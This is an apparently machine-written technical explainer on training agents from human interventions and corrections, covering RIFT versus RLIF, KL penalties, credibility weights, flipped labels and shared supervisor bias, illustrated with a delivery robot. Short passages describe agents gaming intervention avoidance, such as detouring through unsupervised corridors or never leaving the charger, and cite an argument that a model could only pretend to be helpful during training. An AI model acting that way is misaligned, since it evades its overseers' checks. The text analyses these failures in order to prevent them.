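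One argument for training an agent to avoid interventions instead of copying them is that people are better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied this would learn to brake hard at the last moment, while a car that learned to avoid the intervention would stay out of that position.

RLIF can work with a supervisor who acts poorly, as long as the supervisor intervenes at the right times. In one simulated walking task, the supervisor's own policy scored only about 20 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. RLIF reached 103 when the supervisor intervened mainly on actions that a good judge would consider worse than the supervisor's own, and 19 when the interventions were random. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold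 a cloth with a 95% success rate.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that even well-timed interventions can rule out one kind of bad behaviour without determining which of the remaining behaviours the agent should choose. Suppose a supervisor watches the delivery robot constantly and stops it whenever it passes within 0.8 m of someone. The robot can avoid every stop by passing at 1 m, waiting until the corridor is empty, or never leaving its charging station.

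Their geometric argument represents each policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If policies can mix actions at random in any proportion, the possible lists form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has many dimensions. A policy's intervention rate is the sum of the frequencies in its list, each multiplied by the probability of an intervention for that action in that state. Because this sum is linear, it is lowest on a flat part of the polytope's surface, which can be a single corner, an edge or a whole side.

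Pronovost and colleagues call the set of policies that minimise interventions the minimal-intervention face. If the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, the face is a single corner, and avoiding interventions is enough to find the best policy. If the supervisor objects only to one dangerous action, the face is large and includes many useless policies. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an intervention strategy is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face, where a smaller difference means a more informative strategy.

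If nobody supervises a robot in a building's back corridors, nothing it does there leads to an intervention. A robot that learns only to avoid interventions may then start taking detours through those corridors. Developers should therefore leave unsupervised runs out of the training data instead of recording them as runs with no penalty.

### Letting the prior policy choose

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the prior policy to choose among the policies that avoid interventions. It minimises:

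expected interventions + β × KL(new policy ‖ prior policy)

Both terms add up over time, with later steps counting for less. β is the KL penalty, which Pronovost and colleagues write as ω.

Suppose that when the delivery robot meets a pedestrian, under the prior policy it passes at 0.6 m 90% of the time, passes at 1.0 m 9% of the time, and waits 1% of the time. The supervisor stops every pass at 0.6 m. The KL solution given earlier applies to a single decision like this, with a reward of minus the probability of a stop. With β = 0.2, the share of passes at 0.6 m falls from 90% to 6%. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.04%.

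As β approaches zero, close passes disappear and the other two options keep their original ratio of nine to one. The robot then passes at 1.0 m 90% of the time and waits the other 10%. RLIF favours neither option. The version that Pronovost and colleagues analyse adds a small bonus for entropy (randomness in the choice of action), so it would choose each option half of the time.

Their main theorem extends this to sequences of decisions. It assumes that at least one policy avoids interventions completely. They first remove every action that such a policy can never take. This includes actions that draw no stop themselves but make a later one possible whatever the robot does next, such as entering a corridor too narrow to pass anyone at 1.0 m. Among the remaining policies the intervention term is always zero, so only the KL penalty matters:

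KL(new ‖ prior) = −(entropy of new policy) − average of log(prior probability)

Minimising this is the same as maximising the entropy plus the average log-probability. Wherever interventions leave a choice, the reward is therefore the log of the prior policy's probability. In the example, the reward is log 0.09 = −2.4 for passing at 1.0 m and log 0.01 = −4.6 for waiting. Under RLIF, both have a reward of zero.

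Corrections get full weight in deciding what the robot avoids, while the prior policy decides what it does instead. This preserves good habits that nobody commented on, but also inherited flaws that never prompt a supervisor to stop the robot. If the supervisor in the corridor reacts only to passes closer than 0.5 m, the robot will keep passing at 0.6 m.

Pronovost and colleagues also prove that RIFT never leads to more interventions than the prior policy, whatever the value of β. RIFT would keep the prior policy if the new policy had a higher total of interventions plus penalty. The prior policy's penalty is zero, so the new policy cannot lead to more interventions. A method that favours entropy lacks this guarantee, because a large enough entropy bonus makes the agent act almost at random.

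Fewer interventions don't guarantee better work, though. Another of their propositions is that if at least two policies remain on the face, no selection rule is best for every possible reward. Any other policy on the face takes some action at a different rate from the selected policy, so a reward for taking that action, or for avoiding it, makes the other policy better. The delivery robot's prior policy hardly ever waits, for example, but waiting might be right in a hospital corridor full of patients on crutches. The choice of rule stops mattering only when interventions are so informative that all remaining policies are about equally good.

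### Running the method

RIFT alternates between collecting data and training until the agent performs well enough. During data collection, the agent runs until it finishes or the supervisor stops it. Each stop gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. Residual Q-Learning then adds this reward to the one implicit in the prior policy.

If the code records a stop as the end of the task, the agent loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards, which is a much bigger loss than 1. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with no penalty for stops. The policy should have stayed the same, but it learned to avoid interventions and its success rate collapsed. They solve this by treating a stop as an interruption, so that training still counts the reward the agent could have expected from that point on. A developer who overlooks this setting gives the corrections far more weight than β alone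 would.

They also replace the prior policy's probabilities with a normal distribution of fixed width around its preferred action, because the original probabilities made training unstable. The fixed width has a side benefit, which is that the penalty for departing from the prior policy is no longer larger where its demonstrators happened to agree.

### Experiments with simulated supervisors

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF on standard simulated control tasks. The supervisor was a program that used a policy trained on the true reward. It stopped the agent whenever an action was worse than the best available one by more than a set margin, and a wider margin made the interventions less informative. The prior policies were learned by imitation and varied in quality. RIFT consistently did better, and its advantage was largest when interventions were uninformative and the prior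 policy was good. RLIF had less to learn from in these experiments than in its original ones, where the supervisor could also take over for a few steps.

The clearest example is Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently between two flags. In one version, the supervisor intervened only if the craft descended too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid interventions, but RLIF did so by staying away from the ground, while RIFT landed. When the supervisor reacted only to horizontal movement, however, RIFT sometimes crashed the craft into the ground, a failure that never triggered an intervention.

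In another version, the supervisor's rule was so strict that it would have stopped even the expert's landings. RIFT learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. The prior policy therefore influenced the agent without limiting it to behaviour the prior policy had already shown.

β needed little tuning. Results stayed close to the best when β varied by a factor of 10 to 100, and they matched or beat RLIF over a much wider range. For a given prior policy, the best β fell as interventions became more informative. The credibility formula also lowers the penalty as evidence improves. But the experiment varied how much each intervention revealed, not the number of interventions, so it doesn't test the rule that β should fall as k/n.

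Further experiments, reported in the appendix, made the supervisor slow or unreliable. The table gives success rates on Lunar Lander.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of faulty steps | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of faulty steps | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 80% of good runs by mistake | 47% | 92% |
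| Stops 99% of good runs by mistake | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's margins of error across repetitions were mostly between 14 and 25 points, so small differences in its column mean little. RIFT performed better with missed faults than with false alarms, because a missed fault only weakens the average penalty, while a false alarm also ends the run before the agent can see what would have happened next.

These results aren't comparable to the catch rates of real people, so they are less reassuring than they look. The simulated supervisor missed each faulty step independently. If a fault lasts for 20 steps, a supervisor that misses 90% of steps in this way still has an 88% chance of catching it. A distracted person misses the whole episode, as most of Anthropic's testers missed the one dangerous command they saw. The simulated supervisor also watched all 2.5 million steps of training, which would take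 a person about 99 hours at seven steps a second, the rate of the peg-inserting robot described earlier.

None of these experiments involved human subjects. Pronovost and colleagues say they needed precise control over the interventions to test their theory, and they leave human supervisors to future work. A study with people would need to check whether RIFT still works when misses come in long stretches and supervisors pay less attention as the agent improves.

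The RIFT experiments also included a case in which the method was expected to fail. A prior policy was trained from scratch only to avoid interventions, and it landed successfully in nearly 50% of attempts. Fine-tuning it with RIFT left the success rate almost unchanged, however informative the interventions were. The policy had already learned what it could from interventions, and its probabilities contained no other information about how to land.

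## Adjusting for unreliable, biased and outdated corrections

The weight n/(n + k) treats all corrections alike, but some supervisors steer more steadily than others, a whole team can share a misjudgement, and people's wishes can change after the robot has recorded them. Corrections may also lie so far from the prior policy's behaviour that one of them must be badly wrong. The examples below keep the delivery robot's earlier values of s = 0.4 m, τ = 0.2 m and k = 4.

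### Supervisors with different scatter

The credibility formula weights the corrections and the prior policy by the inverse of their variances, and the same rule works for corrections from different people. If the supervisor who made correction i has a variance of sᵢ², that correction counts as s²/sᵢ² ordinary ones:

effective n = sum of s²/sᵢ² over all corrections

Z = effective n / (effective n + k)

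Corrections from a supervisor with a standard deviation of 0.8 m instead of 0.4 m have four times the variance, so each one counts a quarter as much.

Suppose such a supervisor made two of the four takeovers described earlier, at 1.3 and 0.8 m, and an ordinary supervisor made the other two, at 0.9 and 1.0 m. The effective n is 2.5, so Z is 0.38. The weighted average is 0.97 m, and the robot passes at 0.74 m. If developers counted all four equally and used Z = 0.5, the robot would pass at 0.80 m and the typical error would be 19 cm, hardly better than the prior policy's 20 cm. The right weights reduce the error to 16 cm. Ignoring the erratic supervisor would be almost as good, because two such corrections contain so little information.

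The weights are only as accurate as the estimates of each supervisor's variance. After four corrections, a 90% confidence interval for a supervisor's variance runs from 0.4 to 8.5 times the estimate. Developers should therefore start from the whole team's variance and move towards each supervisor's own estimate as their corrections accumulate.

A supervisor's personal details are unlikely to show how reliable their corrections are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether demographic, psychological and behavioural traits predict how inconsistent a person's judgements are. In two datasets, the effects were too small to be useful for screening people or weighting their judgements. In one of them, inconsistency varied more between topics than between people, so a supervisor who is reliable in corridors may be unreliable in crowded squares.

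Training can use the same principle. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preferences and found that they often gave the same answer quite different scores. They then multiplied the KL penalty for each output by σ², the variance of its ten scores. The best policy becomes:

new policy ∝ prior policy × exp(reward / βσ²)

In the earlier example, the prior policy chose the wider pass 10% of the time, and a reward of 1 with β = 0.5 raised this to 45%. The 45% figure corresponds to σ² = 1. If the standard deviation of the scores doubles, σ² becomes 4 and the same reward raises the share only to 15%.

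In a simulation where the variances ranged from 3 to 100, this method reduced the standard deviation of the policy's results from 0.13 to 0.04 without changing their average. It therefore makes bad outcomes less likely but doesn't necessarily improve the typical one. The ten models also learned from the same labels, so they can agree closely on a mistake in those labels.

### Flipped preferences

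A preference between two outputs has no distance that could scatter. It can only point the right way or the wrong way, and a label that points the wrong way is a flipped label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe the effect with a simple formula. If a share p of people really prefer output A and each label flips with probability ε, then the share of labels that favour A is:

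(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Suppose 80% of people would rather have the robot pass at 1.0 m than at 0.6 m. If a quarter of the labels are flipped (ε = 0.25), only 65% of the logged labels will favour 1.0 m. The lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 15, a factor of 1 − 2ε. Chance variation doesn't shrink with it, so developers need at least 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to measure the preference equally well.

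| Share of labels flipped | Remaining signal | What 100 labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 81 |
| 10% | 80% | 64 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 40% | 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |

If k is four comparisons, 36 sound comparisons should have a weight of 0.9. If a quarter of them are flipped, all 36 together count as only nine sound ones, so their weight should be 0.69.

Estimates of the actual flip rate vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites evidence that the rate exceeds 25% in HH-RLHF, a popular public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers.

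One way to estimate the share of wrong labels is to train a reward model on all the labels and count those that contradict its predictions. *RLTHF* (2025) found that 25% did in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries. Reversing these labels before training raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from. The rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. Some of the reversed labels may have reflected minority preferences rather than mistakes.

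A disagreement rate above 50% suggests a problem other than random error, since pure guessing would give 50%. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the task's official reward in 60% and 55% of cases in two datasets of a simulated robot hand turning a pen. Unless the excess is chance, people were judging something other than the official reward, and training on more of their labels would move the agent further from it.

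Correcting for flipped labels can make training on a small dataset riskier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* explains robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. This correction is right on average over many labels. However, a comparison by Xu, Ye and colleagues shows that it also adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight on each label's gradient. At the start of training, that weight is 0.5 in ordinary DPO and 1 in robust DPO with a flip rate of 25%. A single doubtful label therefore pushes the policy twice as hard, even though it deserves less trust than a clean one. Robust DPO removes the bias, but developers still need a stronger KL penalty to control the extra variance.

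Weighting labels by how far people agree is gentler. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, note that standard training treats a vote of three to two like a unanimous one. Their method estimates everyone's reliability without an answer key, by alternating between two steps:

1. Infer the most probable answer to each comparison, giving more influence to people who currently appear reliable.
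2. Re-estimate each person's reliability from how often they match those answers.

Once the estimates settle, each comparison gets a training weight that rises with the agreement among its reliable judges. The weight stays between 0.5 and 1, so a unanimous vote never counts for more than twice as much as an evenly split one. The method measures reliability by agreement, so if most of a team make the same mistake, anyone who doesn't will look unreliable.

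Training can tolerate many randomly flipped labels if it has enough labels overall. Im and Li prove that, when the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart, the error stays near zero as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin proportional to √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noise-free versions. Performance followed nearly the same trend as with clean labels, although more comparisons seemed necessary before the trend emerged. Most of those flips presumably occurred between nearly equal outputs, where a mistake does little harm. Neither result is very reassuring for sparse corrections, because Im and Li's margin is ten times wider for 36 labels than for 10,000.

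### Feedback read from brain signals

Errors also arise when a machine has to interpret a person's reaction. Two studies from one laboratory at Korea University used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. The brain produces a characteristic signal when someone notices an error, and a neural network can use the recording to estimate the probability p that the person noticed one. For most people, the network was right 70% to 90% of the time. If it errs equally in both directions, the flip formula makes each reading worth between 16% and 64% of a perfect one.

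Both studies trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. They added the brain feedback, multiplied by a fixed weight, to a reward for completing the task. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) tried five weights and got the best results at 0.3.

| Feedback weight | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
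| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

High weights may have amplified the noise in the feedback and made the arm too cautious. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the highest returns with 0.7.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because each is a multiplier whose effect depends on the size of the other rewards, rather than a share like Z. The feedback also had different zero points. It was 0.5 − p in the study that favoured 0.3 and 1 − p in the one that favoured 0.7. With 1 − p, the agent earns something at almost every step, which can reward it for delaying completion if completing the task ends the run. Training lasted 250,000 steps in one study and 150,000 in the other. The success rates in the table have standard deviations of about 40 points,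 so the small differences between 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 may be due to chance.

The contrast shows that developers cannot copy a feedback weight from one set-up to another, even when the feedback comes from the same people. Both studies replayed the same public recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot. But the contrast doesn't show how the best weight depends on the reliability of the feedback. That would require finding the best weight for each person, because the network read some people's signals more accurately than others'. Both studies report results for each person at only one weight.

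Kim, Shin and Lee propose starting with a low weight and raising it during training. They want to let the agent explore freely early, but the credibility weight would also rise as feedback accumulates.

### Errors that a whole team shares

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the corrections have in common. Suppose a team learned to supervise the robot from the same instructor, who liked to leave extra room. If such shared errors have a variance of b², the average of n corrections has a variance of b² + s²/n around what people want, and the best weight becomes:

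Z = τ² / (τ² + b² + s²/n)

The table shows the effect of a shared error of b = 0.1 m.

| Corrections (n) | Z without shared error | Z with b = 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.80 |

However many corrections the team makes, the weight never exceeds 0.8 and the typical error never falls below 9 cm. Corrections from a second team with an independent bias can help much more than further corrections from the first. If the first team has made 36 corrections, four from the second team reduce the typical error from 10.3 to 9.4 cm. The first team would need to make nearly 100 more to achieve the same reduction.

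Shared errors also limit the credibility of large insurance customers. In an earlier textbook chapter, also called *Credibility*, Venter (1987) explains that bad conditions in one year can affect all of a customer's vehicles or factories at once. Data Hewitt published in 1967 show the size of the effect. The largest customers, with an average premium of about $221,000, had a variance of 0.163, compared with the 0.060 expected if variance were inversely proportional to premium.

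Ignoring a small shared error makes the robot only slightly less accurate. With b = 0.1 m and unlimited corrections, giving the corrections full weight leads to a typical error of 10 cm, compared with 9 cm at the best weight. With b = 0.3 m, full weight leads to an error of 30 cm, which is worse than the prior policy's 20 cm. The best weight would then be at most 0.31, for an error of 17 cm. Developers therefore mainly need to know whether b is larger or smaller than τ.

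They cannot learn this from one team's log, because a shared error doesn't add to the scatter. They need two teams that have corrected the robot in the same contexts. The average squared difference between the teams' results is about 2b² plus the noise in each team's average. If two teams with 36 corrections each per context typically differ by 0.2 m, then:

b² = (0.04 − 2 × 0.16/36) / 2 = 0.016

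This gives b = 0.12 m. A fault that both teams share, perhaps even with the agent itself, would still go unnoticed.

The second source can be small if it is independent. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, consider language models that learn from many cheap labels produced by another AI model and a few from people. The AI labels have little noise on average because there are so many, but they share a bias of size B. The best weight on n human labels is:

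B² / (B² + S/n)

This is the credibility formula with the AI's bias in place of τ. S is the variance in human labels that the AI labels don't predict. For the robot, if B is 0.2 m and S is 0.16, k is again 4. If the AI labels predicted half of the variance in human labels, S would fall to 0.08 and k to 2, and four human corrections should get a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.5. This works only if the AI also labels the examples that people labelled, because comparing the two sets of labels reveals its bias.

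Earlier methods remove all of the AI's bias, which is equivalent to setting the weight to 1 and keeps all the noise from the few human labels. Frankel and colleagues instead re-estimate the weight during training and report better results than those methods on language models of up to 3 billion parameters.

### When corrections are far from the prior

The formula gives four corrections a weight of 0.5 whether they average 0.2 m or 1 m more than the prior policy's distance. A gap of 1 m is five times τ, which should raise doubts about the values in the formula. Morris points out that an error in the weight, Z, changes the result in proportion to the gap between the prior and the experience. If Z is wrong by 0.1, the robot's distance is wrong by 2 cm when the gap is 0.2 m, and by 10 cm when it is 1 m.

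Suppose the prior policy is usually about right but occasionally hopeless. In 90% of contexts the wanted distance differs from the policy's by a typical 0.2 m, and in the other 10% by a typical 1.0 m. Four corrections average 1 m more than the policy's distance. The noise in their average has a variance of 0.04, so the gap should have a variance of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 in an ordinary context and 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 in a hopeless one. The relative probability of each explanation is its starting probability times the height of the corresponding bell curve at 1 m:

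ordinary: 0.9 × exp(−1²/0.16) / √0.08 = 0.006

hopeless: 0.1 × exp(−1²/2.08) / √1.04 = 0.061

The context is therefore hopeless with probability 0.061/0.067, or 91%. The right weight is 0.5 in an ordinary context and 1/1.04 = 0.96 in a hopeless one, so the average is:

Z = 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.91 × 0.96 = 0.92

For a gap of 0.2 m, the same calculation gives a weight of 0.52. The best single weight for all gaps would be 0.77, which is too high for ordinary contexts and too low for hopeless ones.

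Suppose instead that the prior policy is always of ordinary quality, but one supervision session in ten goes badly wrong. Perhaps a sensor has slipped, so all four corrections share an extra error with a standard deviation of 1 m. Statisticians call such noise heavy-tailed, because very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The calculation is nearly the same, but the weight on the corrections now falls as the gap between them and the prior policy grows.

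| Gap between corrections and prior | Z if the prior is sometimes hopeless | Z if a session is sometimes faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 m | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 m | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 m | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The same four corrections should move the robot by 92 cm in one case and by 8 cm in the other. Developers can't tell from the corrections alone which distance is right, so when they choose a formula for handling surprising corrections, they are also assuming whether the person or the robot is wrong.

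Some training methods automatically discount corrections that look wrong. The algorithm by Xu, Ye and colleagues estimates the probability that each preference label has been flipped and reduces that label's influence accordingly. The reduction also depends on the model's current predictions. With a flip probability of 25%, a label to which the model assigns a 90% probability keeps 64% of its usual influence, while one to which it assigns 10% keeps 17%. This limits the effect of careless mistakes, but a correct label about an unusual context would also lose influence if most other labels point the other way.

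The best way to tell whether the prior or the first session is wrong is to get corrections from a second, independent supervisor. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely after the first session, and the second supervisor makes four corrections in the same context. If these also average 1 m more than the prior policy's distance, a bad prior becomes about 45 times as likely as a bad first session. If they show no average difference from the prior policy's distance, a bad first session becomes about 45 times as likely as a bad prior. Four more corrections from the original supervisor would not help in the same way, because the sensor might still be out of place. A single outlying correction is easier to judge, since it will differ from the others in its session.

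*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison to test whether a formula or its human critics were wrong. The formula scores crystals by how flat their electron bands are, a feature associated with superconductivity and magnetism. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of band diagrams. If the formula were right and the experts made independent mistakes, two experts who each departed from it on 20% of the diagram pairs should disagree with each other on 32%. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less than expected.

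Some of this could arise because everyone struggles with the same hard pairs, but Okabe and colleagues found the gap was too large for difficulty to explain. They also estimated that only about 5% of the training labels were mistakes, whereas 21% of the votes disagreed with the formula.

Agreement among experts rules out independent carelessness but not a shared prejudice, so evidence from outside the panel is valuable. For example, the compound KCo₂As₂ ranked highly under the experts' preferences, although the formula would discard it, and other researchers had already attributed its unusual magnetic behaviour to a flat band. Comparable evidence for the robot would come from measuring whether pedestrians slow down or step aside when it passes at each distance.

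### Old corrections

If people's wishes drift, recent corrections should count for more than old ones. Venter gives the exact weights for the case in which the wanted value changes by a random amount, with variance d, between one observation and the next. The estimate is updated after each correction:

new estimate = Z × latest correction + (1 − Z) × previous estimate

Here Z is the weight on the latest correction alone. It starts at τ²/(τ² + s²), and after each correction it changes to:

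next Z = (Z + d/s²) / (1 + Z + d/s²)

Without drift, the robot gives each new correction a weight of 1/5, then 1/6, then 1/7 and so on, which reproduces the ordinary formula. If the wanted distance typically shifts by 2 cm between corrections, or 10 cm over 25 of them, the weight on the latest correction levels off at 0.049, and each older correction counts for about 5% less than the one after it. The typical error levels off at about 9 cm, roughly what 16 corrections would achieve without drift.

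In the earlier example, 36 corrections averaged 1.0 m before people's preference changed, and another 36 averaged 0.7 m afterwards. With equal weights, the robot passed at 0.84 m. With these drift weights, it would pass at about 0.75 m.

Recent actuarial models estimate the rate of forgetting from data. In Morris's model, each year's record counts λ times as much as the following year's. The estimates of λ for US commercial vehicle insurers were 0.60 for small companies, 0.84 for medium-sized ones and 0.13 for large ones. A large company's latest year is precise, so older years add little but outdated information. Small companies' records are noisier and need to be averaged over several years. Venter's formula implies the same pattern, because d/s² is larger when the noise is small. An agent can therefore forget old corrections quickly in a busy corridor that gets dozens a month, but should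 keep them for longer in a rarely used one.

Morris also found that adding decay after fixing the rest of the formula raised the prediction error for small companies by 34%. Those companies' own records had a weight of about 0.8, so when the decay rate suited the training years but not the later ones, most of the resulting error carried into the predictions. Estimating λ and the credibility weights together avoided this.

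In Venter's model, the last estimate stands when corrections stop arriving. *Exponential Seniority Weighting Chain-Ladder Reserving* (Wüthrich, 2026) is about the money insurers set aside for claims they haven't finished paying. Its model can also pull the estimate back towards a fixed baseline. After each period, the new estimate is a weighted average of the old one, with weight Δ, and the baseline, with weight 1 − Δ.

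Suppose the robot has learned to pass at 1.0 m, its baseline is still the prior policy's 0.6 m, and Δ is 0.9 a month. After six months without corrections it would pass at 0.81 m, and after a year at 0.71 m. This drift back is sensible if the corrections reflected something temporary, such as building work in the corridor. If the prior policy was simply wrong, the method gradually restores its flaw in the places where nobody corrected the robot because it was behaving well. Developers can reduce this risk by including the average offset from all contexts in the baseline.

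Gradual forgetting is a poor response to a sudden change. If a corridor becomes part of a hospital ward, corrections from the week before may be worth very little, but a decay of 5% per correction would take about 14 new corrections to halve their influence. Developers who know when the change happened can use a large value of d for that one step, which raises the weight on the next correction. The weight then falls again.

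When the supervisor changes, developers should make a different adjustment: keep both supervisors' corrections and combine them with the formula for shared errors. The old corrections are as accurate as before, and what pedestrians want hasn't changed. The new supervisor has a separate bias, so discarding the old set would lose the benefit of having two independent sources.

Replacing the pretrained model causes the most abrupt change, because each offset was measured from what the old model would have done. Suppose the new model passes at 0.9 m. If the robot keeps its old offset of +0.4 m, it will pass at 1.3 m and may hit the wall. The human action of 1.0 m is still good evidence, and the correct offset from the new model is +0.1 m. Developers can calculate this offset only if the log contains enough about the situation to run the new model on it, as well as the human's action, which an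 unexplained stop does not provide.

The new model also needs its own τ. If its typical error is 0.1 m instead of 0.2 m, k rises from 4 to 16, and the four old corrections have a combined weight of 0.2. The robot would then pass at 0.92 m. If the new model's training data already included those four corrections, developers should leave them out of n, or they will count twice.

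## Finding inherited flaws that survive correction

Even with a well-chosen credibility weight, the delivery robot may still pass people at 0.6 m after months of supervision. An inherited flaw can persist for six reasons:

1. No correction reached the context.
2. The KL penalty stayed fixed while corrections accumulated.
3. The prior policy almost never takes the right action.
4. The residual cannot express the correction.
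5. The supervisors share the flaw.
6. Training suppressed the flaw, and further training brings it back.

Collecting more corrections helps with only some of these problems, so developers need to find out which one they have.

### Contexts without corrections

Where nobody has corrected the robot, Z is zero, and its behaviour depends entirely on the prior policy and any offset pooled from other contexts. These contexts are easy to find if the log records exposure. Two hundred passes without a correction under an attentive supervisor are good evidence that people are content with the behaviour. If there were no supervised passes, developers should send a supervisor there or stage the situation.

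A rule for ending training can leave such gaps. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, MEReQ, stops once people control the agent for less than a chosen share of the time, such as 5%. Suppose the robot spends 4% of its driving time in the troublesome corridors, and the supervisor takes over on every pass through them but never elsewhere. The overall intervention rate is then 4%, so training ends before the robot has learned anything from those takeovers. A separate threshold for each context would prevent this.

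A flaw is harder to find when it looks like good behaviour wherever people can observe it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that a language model learning to act as an AI assistant could settle on a character that is helpful or one that only pretends to be. Both would give the same answers during training, so no correction could separate them. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the robot could have a simple version of the problem. A policy that keeps 1.0 m from pedestrians and a policy that drives down the middle of the corridor behave identically until someone walks down the middle. Developers have to test situations where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

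### A penalty that stays fixed

As derived earlier, a fixed KL penalty gives corrections the same total weight however many there are. This shows up when the passing distance levels off short of what people want while corrections keep arriving. Lowering β as corrections accumulate, or summing them in the reward instead of averaging them, fixes this.

### Overturning a confident prior policy

Some decisions allow no compromise. In a very narrow corridor, the robot must either wait for a pedestrian or squeeze past. Suppose people want it to wait, but the prior policy waits 1% of the time and squeezes past the other 99%. If we treat these percentages as the starting probabilities that each action is right, the odds in favour of waiting are 1 to 99.

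Each correction points to the right action with probability q, independently of the others. By Bayes' theorem, a correction in favour of waiting multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), so after n unanimous corrections:

odds of waiting = (1/99) × (q / (1 − q))ⁿ

If corrections are right 90% of the time, each one multiplies the odds in favour of waiting by 9. After two corrections the odds are 81 to 99, still against waiting. After three they are 729 to 99, a probability of 88%. If corrections are right only 60% of the time, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and it takes 12 corrections to overturn the prior policy.

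| Prior probability of the right action | Corrections needed if each is 90% reliable | Corrections needed if each is 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 18 |
| One in a million | 7 | 35 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Confidence alone therefore does little to prevent correction. When people are right 90% of the time, making the right action 10,000 times less likely adds only four to the number of corrections needed. Low reliability raises that number by more than the table shows, because people who are right 60% of the time rarely agree 12 times in a row. Each correction in favour of squeezing past cancels one in favour of waiting, so waiting needs a lead of 12. With six right and four wrong in every ten, that takes about 60 corrections.

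Training doesn't necessarily follow this arithmetic. Under a KL penalty, waiting becomes more likely than squeezing past only if it earns at least β × ln 99, or about 4.6β, more reward. If it earns 1 more, β must be below 0.22, or below 0.07 if the prior probability of waiting is one in a million. A prior probability of zero stays at zero for any β, because the best policy in Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account is the prior multiplied by the evidence.

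Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but they can come close. If the prior policy's passing distance has a mean of 0.6 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, its probability density at 1.0 m is about 1/3,000 of the density at 0.6 m. With a standard deviation of 0.02 m, the ratio is about 1/10⁸⁷. If 0.6 m and 1.0 m were the only two options, overturning the less confident policy would take four corrections that are each 90% reliable, and overturning the more confident one would take 92.

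Learning by trial and error also makes inherited flaws harder to correct, because the agent finds out the reward only for actions it tries. An action with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 100 attempts, but an action with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.01% chance. The sign of this problem is that supervisors keep making the same correction, but the agent never takes the action they want when left alone.

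Takeovers help because they put the missing action into the training data, where a cloning loss can raise its probability directly. Developers can also mix some random choice into the prior policy. If, 5% of the time, the robot chose between waiting and squeezing past with equal probability, waiting would have a probability of at least 2.5%, and two corrections of 90% reliability would be enough to make it the more likely choice. Random choices near pedestrians are dangerous, so developers should add them only in simulation or in the calculation.

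### Residuals that cannot express the correction

Policy Decorator, an earlier method that Iavorskaia and colleagues mention, limits the size of the residual. This is a sensible precaution against a badly trained residual, but it can also leave part of an inherited fault in place. If the limit is 0.2 m, the robot's passing distance in the troublesome corridors can rise only to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 m, so half of the 0.4 m fault remains. With k = 4, the robot reaches the limit after four corrections, and later ones have no effect.

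How often a 0.2 m limit on the residual is too low depends on the prior error variance. If the offsets people want are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of τ = 0.2 m, about a third of contexts need a residual larger than 0.2 m, but only about 5% need more than 0.4 m. When the limit is too low, the residual is exactly 0.2 m in many different contexts. Developers can raise the limit where many corrections support a larger change, or apply the shared offset separately so that it doesn't use up the limit.

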